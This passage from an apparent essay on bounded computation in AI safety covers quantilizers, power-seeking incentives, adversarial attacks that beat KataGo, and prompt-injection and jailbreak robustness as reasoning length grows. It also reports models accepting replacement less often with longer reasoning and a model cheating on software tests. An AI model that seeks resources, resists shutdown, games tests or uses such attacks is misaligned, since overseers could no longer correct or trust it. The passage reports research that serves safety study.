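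Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee. The answer returned is one of the n, so its harm can't exceed the total harm of all n, which averages n times the base harm. The best of 10 answers therefore has the same limit on average harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. But the quantilizer's choice is, on average, at the 95th percentile of estimated value, compared with the 91st for the best of 10.

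But a quantilizer has to find where the top tenth begins. It can draw 100 answers and pick one of the best 10 at random, which keeps the factor of 10 and raises the average to nearly the 95th percentile, but takes ten times as much computation as picking the best of 10. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this is a lot of computation for the benefit, and that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. That criticism is fair. Designers can use the bound to see how much risk they accept for a better result, but it doesn't remove that risk.

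### Finding a base distribution to trust

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples. But the paper doesn't explain where such a heap comes from or how to estimate the share of rotten apples. It also cautions that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied quantilizing to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, but left open when such an agent could adjust its own threshold.

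Taylor's own results show where human behaviour, the obvious base, may fail. One problem arises when ordinary actions have large effects, both good and bad. Suppose a typical action does 5 units of harm and 6 of good. The bound applies only to the harm, so with q = 0.1 it allows up to 50 units of harm without guaranteeing that the good also increases.

Another problem arises when an agent makes many decisions. With q = 0.1, quantilizing three decisions separately can make a particular sequence of three actions 1,000 times as likely as in the base distribution. If harm adds up from one decision to the next, the expected total is still at most 10 times that of the base distribution. But harm that comes from a combination of actions can become up to 1,000 times as likely, as when three harmless-looking changes to a program together open it to attack. Quantilizing over complete plans restores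 the factor of 10, but sampling and ranking those plans takes more computation as they get longer.

There is also no established way to train a quantilizer. An advocate of risk-averse AI, a related idea, calls this an open problem in a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. A language model trained on human text might serve as a base, but it can give a harmful answer a higher probability than a careful person would. So whether settling for good enough is safe depends at least as much on where the agent's options come from as on how high its standard is.

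### Computation as something worth acquiring

A shortage of computation limits what an agent can do, which gives it a motive to get more hardware, and it may be able to do so. In an earlier example, a quick heuristic was worth 78 points after the deduction for time and a slow one 70, but on a machine ten times as fast the slow one was worth 88. An agent that optimises would therefore give up as many as 10 points per task for the faster machine. Over 1,000 tasks, that is 10,000 points, enough to justify a good deal of effort to get the machine.

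A satisficer with a standard of 75 has no such motive, because the quick heuristic already meets it. With a standard of 85, it can't succeed without the faster machine, so it has a stronger reason to seek one. An agent that adjusts its aspiration level, as Simon proposed, could lower its standard to 78 instead. Designers can also penalise the agent for the computation it uses. That works only for computation they can measure, and it gives the agent more reason to use any computer whose use they don't measure.

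An agent that chooses at random among good options can still have a motive to acquire resources. Suppose ten outcomes are possible, and the agent can reach one with its present computer but needs a second computer for the other nine. If its goal is equally likely to rank the ten in any order, the best outcome requires the second computer nine times in ten. A random choice from the best five requires it just as often. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves results of this kind for a wide class of decision rules, including a quantilizer that gives every outcome the same base probability.

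This is consistent with Taylor's bound, because an agent that chose uniformly among the ten outcomes would already acquire the second computer nine times in ten. If the base is human behaviour and people take over someone else's computer once in 10,000 tasks, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in 1,000 tasks. Whether that is safe enough depends on how many tasks the agent performs.

### Doubt about the goal as an alternative

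Some researchers would rather have an agent treat its objective as uncertain than have it settle for a good-enough result on an objective that may be wrong. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to learn from the person's choices. The robot can act, do nothing, or propose a plan and let the person either approve it or switch the robot off.

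Suppose the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten. If the robot is certain that its plan is worth 10, acting is worth 10 and asking is worth 9, so it doesn't ask. Now suppose the robot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the plan is worth −100 to the person. Acting is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Asking is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 7.1, because the person will usually stop a bad plan.

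Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot always stays under supervision if the person is fully rational. When the person's rationality is limited, the robot stays under supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about what the person wants, and even that may not be enough. In the example, the robot stops asking once the chance of a bad plan falls below about 1.1 per cent.

They also show that the usual way of collecting preferences can undermine the robot's willingness to ask. Annotators must choose one of two answers even when they find them impossible to compare. They may then choose differently the next time, which makes them look less rational than they are. Letting people leave such pairs unranked would avoid this. The paper also proposes giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of value from the task can outweigh them.

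An agent of this kind still optimises, but with limited computation. Bayesian updating means revising the probability of each possible set of preferences after every observed choice, and doing this exactly is usually intractable. The agent can approximate it by keeping a sample of candidates and giving more weight to those that fit the person's choices. In the example, if the agent draws only five candidates from its beliefs, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of them represents the case in which the plan is worth −100. If none does, the agent will be certain that the plan is good and act without asking. With 50 candidates, the chance of missing that case is 0.5 per cent, so here the agent with more computation is safer.

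## How shortcuts fail, and whether more computation prevents it

With 50 candidates instead of five, the supervised robot nearly always considers the case in which its plan does harm. The extra computation helps only because the robot's beliefs include that case. If they didn't, the robot would never ask its supervisor, even after drawing five million candidates. Learned heuristics often have such gaps because their training data contained few or no examples of the conditions in which they fail.

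In shortcut learning, a system learns a rule that works in training but relies on a regularity that doesn't hold everywhere the system is used. Suppose nearly every training photograph of a cow also shows grass. A network can label these photographs well by detecting grass, but it will miss a cow on a beach. Unlike overfitting, this problem doesn't shrink with more data from the same source, because nearly all the cows in the extra photographs stand on grass too. For the same reason, a test on held-out photographs from that source doesn't reveal the shortcut.

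How often a shortcut fails depends on who chooses the cases. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, and one cow in 1,000 stands somewhere without grass, the network misses 0.1 per cent of cows. But someone who wants it to fail can show it only cows on beaches, and it will miss all of them.

### A superhuman program that loses to weak players

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. In self-play, each side gains by exploiting the other's mistakes, so one might expect training to have removed any that are easy to exploit.

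In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. An early version won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search by getting it to end the game too soon. A hand-written rule against ending early stopped this, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

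The researchers then trained a new attacker against the version with that rule. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it does not beat KataGo by being better at Go overall. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time.

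To defend against the attack, KataGo's developer has since added positions from it to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues retested KataGo after this change. They also tried alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. As a separate defence, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer. The table gives the results of both studies, along with one from *Beyond the Board*, the research organisation FAR.AI's account of the work. In every row after the first two, the attacker had trained against the defended program.

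| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on the attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on the attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
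| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but this defence takes a great deal of computation. In the first two rows, about 2,400 times as many simulations lowered the attacker's win rate by only 25 percentage points, and 10 million simulations take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The 72 per cent figure comes from only 50 games. Extra search probably helps so little because the network guides it. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search can correct the mistake only after finding the capture.

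KataGo's developer suspected that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails for larger groups. Such a rule would be a shortcut in the sense above. The transformer's defeat shows that convolution is not the only cause, but a transformer can also learn a local rule, so the developer may still be right. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never have to deal with such rings.

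Each defence worked well against the attacks used in training. With a little search, the program that went through nine rounds reliably beat all the earlier attackers, but it lost to new variants of the same strategy. These variants look nearly alike to a human, and a novice can learn to avoid them from a short explanation. The program apparently learned the individual variants without the general idea. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers currently have the advantage. But finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them during the nine rounds, so a way to find attacks with less computation would let developers train against many more.

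OpenAI has since used a similar method for language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model, trained by self-play, that found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reports that the new model is highly robust but that the problem is "far from solved".

### When longer reasoning helps

A language model that reasons for longer also depends on what it learned in training, but it can check a draft answer against its instructions. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to mislead. In one test, a model was told to solve a mathematics problem and ignore an accompanying passage, which an attacker had written to make it give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Longer passages made the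 attack stronger, but at any given length, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with web pages that contained planted instructions, although OpenAI had not trained the models against these attacks.

An attacker who kept rephrasing requests for harmful information succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules. The same information can have both harmless and harmful uses, and even human reviewers often disagreed about whether an answer broke the policy. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't close the loopholes in a vague one.

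Longer reasoning made it harder, but still possible, to get o1-preview to break its rules. Forty people tried without knowing which of five levels of reasoning the model was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. These averages are rough because each is based on only 20 successful attacks.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result for open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When the limit on reasoning was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B ignored about 75 per cent of planted instructions, up from about 35 per cent. Refusals of openly harmful requests hardly changed in any of the models.

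But these figures cover only the final answer. The researchers also checked whether the unwanted content appeared anywhere in the reasoning. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of traces free of it fell from about 90 per cent to under 20 per cent as the limit rose. Part of the reason is that longer traces have more chances to include it. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, the chance of a leak is 1 per cent over 100 tokens and 80 per cent over 16,000. Mentioning a planted instruction in the trace does no harm if the model then ignores it, but leaking a password does if the attacker can read the trace. Wu and colleagues add that hiding the trace does not fully solve the problem, because a model that uses tools while it reasons can do damage before it gives its answer.

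As with KataGo's search, extra computation helps most when training has already given the model roughly the right knowledge. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that, for models that interpret manipulated images, the benefit of extra reasoning depended largely on how close those images were to the model's training data.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In one question, they mention an apple and an orange, add irrelevant statements about probability, and ask how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with long reasoning. When the irrelevant material was computer code, accuracy fell to about 80 per cent.

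The researchers also tested models without setting how long they reasoned. They collected five answers to each question and compared those with the shortest and longest reasoning. When questions included five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent with the shortest reasoning to 30 per cent with the longest. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model may reason for longer when it is already making mistakes. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, R1 showed no such decline on this task.

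Some of the mistakes look like shortcut learning within the reasoning. In one question, there is a room with a 50.7 per cent chance that two people in it share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. The models often recognised the famous birthday problem and started on its complicated solution, although the answer is one. OpenAI's o3 did better on such questions when the researchers added more irrelevant material, probably because the birthday problem became harder to recognise.

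In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict much less. Take-the-best avoids this mistake by stopping at the most valid cue. Showing the models 8 or 16 students with their actual grades largely solved the problem.

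These findings seem to contradict OpenAI's, since counting two fruits is a clear task. One difference is that OpenAI's models were told which text to ignore, whereas nothing in the fruit question marked the probability statements as irrelevant. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models rather than between the two studies, since o3 stayed accurate with distracting statements and improved with distracting code in the controlled tests.

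Gema and colleagues also tested 15 sets of questions about safety. In one set, the model is told, for example, that its developers will replace it with a better assistant, and is asked whether it is okay with that. Claude Sonnet 4's share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60 to 47 per cent with longer reasoning, while o3's rose from 72 to 76 per cent and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71 per cent. The researchers singled out this set because its trend was clear, and most of the others showed little or no consistent change. A multiple-choice answer about shutdown is also poor evidence of what a model would do, and Sonnet 4's reasoning often included doubts about whether its stated preference was real. Still, the result shows that a safety test at one length of reasoning may not predict a model's answers at another.

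Training can change how the length of a model's reasoning affects its accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes audio models whose answers to questions about sound got no better, and sometimes worse, with longer reasoning. After the researchers rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 per cent. When they also penalised needless reasoning, accuracy peaked at 77.1 per cent with about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

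### Proposing cheaply and checking exactly

A model that reviews its own answer may repeat the mistake that produced it. It is safer to use a heuristic to propose answers and a separate, exact procedure to check them. A bad heuristic then wastes time but can't cause a wrong answer to be accepted, as with the planners that used heuristics written by language models.

Suppose each independent try is right 60 per cent of the time. With a perfect checker, three tries solve 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6 per cent of problems, and no wrong answer gets through. Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 5 per cent of wrong ones. Each try then produces an accepted right answer 60 per cent of the time, an accepted wrong one 2 per cent of the time, and a rejected one 38 per cent of the time. After up to three tries, about 91.5 per cent of problems end with a right answer, 3.0 per cent with a wrong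 one and 5.5 per cent with none.

More tries reduce the share of unsolved problems but do nothing for the reliability of accepted answers. If p is the chance that a try is right and f is the share of wrong answers that the checker passes, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − p) · f / (p + (1 − p) · f).

In this example, 3.2 per cent of accepted answers are wrong, however many tries the agent makes. On a harder problem, where only 1 try in 100 is right, the same checker accepts about five wrong answers for every right one. To keep wrong answers to 1 per cent of those accepted, it could accept no more than about one in every 10,000 wrong answers it checks. So a checker that seems good enough on easy tasks can be useless on hard ones, where people most want many tries.

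The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. If a model always succeeds on 60 per cent of problems and always fails on the rest, three tries solve no more problems than one try. A checker that learned from the same data as the model may share its shortcuts and so accept the mistakes the model tends to make.

A program can check an answer exactly when a right answer has a short proof, as in NP. It can quickly confirm that a tour is under 1,000 kilometres, that a timetable has no clashes, that a plan reaches its goal in a formal model, or that each step of a formal mathematical proof follows from the ones before. Checking that a tour is the shortest, or that a program has no security flaw, is much harder because it means ruling out every shorter tour or every possible attack. Checking a winning move in Go is hard for the same reason, since the move has to win against every reply.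 This is one reason KataGo couldn't avoid its mistakes just by checking its moves.

Many tasks have only partial checks. Software tests cover the cases that someone thought to include, and a model can pass them by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. The only way to check advice to a friend may be to wait and see what happens. Even an exact check applies only to the problem as stated. A route planner can prove that its route is valid on the map, but the route may cross a bridge that closed this morning.

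### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

In moral and safety decisions, too, an agent can either follow fixed rules, such as never transferring money without approval, or work out the consequences of each option and choose the best. Following rules takes little computation and is predictable, but it doesn't allow for exceptions. Working out the consequences can account for them, but it may take more computation than the agent has.

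Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examined the problems an agent has to solve to follow three families of moral theory. Consequentialism judges actions by their outcomes, deontology by duties and rules, and virtue ethics by good character, which an agent has to develop through learning. Most of the problems were intractable, and some were undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve them in every case. An agent that weighs outcomes faces a vast number of possible plans and has to work out causes and effects in a world it can only partly observe.

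Stenseke illustrates the difficulty with a salad bar. Ingredients can spoil one another, so rating each one separately doesn't find the best salad, and 30 ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 combinations. A government choosing among 30 public-health measures that affect one another faces the same number of combinations.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The result applies only to agents that must meet a moral theory's ideal in every case. People have limited computation too, so it gives no reason to think that a machine must do worse than a person.

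Following rules can also take a lot of computation. A rule takes little only when it is easy to tell whether it applies. A program can quickly check whether a transfer has approval. But an agent following the rule "never deceive anyone" has to predict what its listener will come to believe, and one following "act only as everyone could act" has to work out what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

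Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe how an agent could divide limited computation within a moral decision. They represent everyone affected as points in a network, with a link from one to another wherever the first directly influences the second. Breadth is the number of points and links that the agent considers separately. Depth is the number of steps ahead, H, for which it works out the consequences. The agent then estimates the value of a course of action as

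U(0) + γ·U(1) + γ²·U(2) + … + γ^H·U(H),

where U(t) is the total welfare after t steps and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. An agent can save computation by treating people as a group, but then it must treat everyone in the group identically, which is just what a fixed rule does. It can also look less far ahead. With γ at 0.9, an agent that stops after ten steps ignores 31 per cent of the total weight.

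Suppose that each step takes one unit of computation per person and one per pair of people. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, so a budget of 50,500 units covers ten steps. For ten people, the same budget covers 918 steps. These figures are for a single course of action, and even two choices at each step give 1,024 possible courses over ten steps. The agent therefore cannot calculate thoroughly for many people over a long period, and has to simplify some part of the calculation.

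Kanwal and colleagues infer that moral theories are efficient strategies for different situations rather than rival accounts of what is right. This plausibly explains why people who usually weigh consequences also keep simple rules. But the formula assumes that only total welfare matters, which many deontologists deny. Someone with ample computation could still think it wrong to kill one person to save five. Kanwal and colleagues also suggest that AI systems should extend their moral reasoning as their resources grow, instead of copying human judgements. More resources bring an agent closer to whatever objective it has, so this is safe only if the objective is right and longer reasoning improves the agent's decisions. The tests on distracted models give reason to check the second condition.

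An agent can follow a rule in ordinary cases and calculate when something looks unusual. Suppose the rule is wrong in 100 of 10,000 decisions, and a full calculation takes 1 unit of computation and is always right. A quick test flags 500 decisions for calculation, including 90 of the 100 that the rule gets wrong.

| Total cost | If a mistake costs 20 | If a mistake costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 2,000 | 20,000 |
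| Calculation every time | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rule, with calculation for flagged cases | 700 | 2,500 |

The combination has by far the lowest figure in both columns, as long as exceptions occur at their usual rate. An opponent who discovers one of the ten unflagged exceptions can present it repeatedly, as the Go attackers did with the ring, and the agent will be wrong every time. If the agent calculated in every case instead, the opponent could try to mislead the calculation.

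To prevent the most serious harms, designers can use a narrow rule as an exact check on a flexible agent. For example, the agent can use any reasoning to choose payments, while a separate program blocks every transfer that lacks a valid approval. The check works even if someone has misled the agent, provided the agent can't alter the program or forge approvals. It will sometimes block a payment that should have gone through, which a person can then review. It won't stop an unwise payment that has been approved, and nobody knows how to write a similar check for "do no harm".
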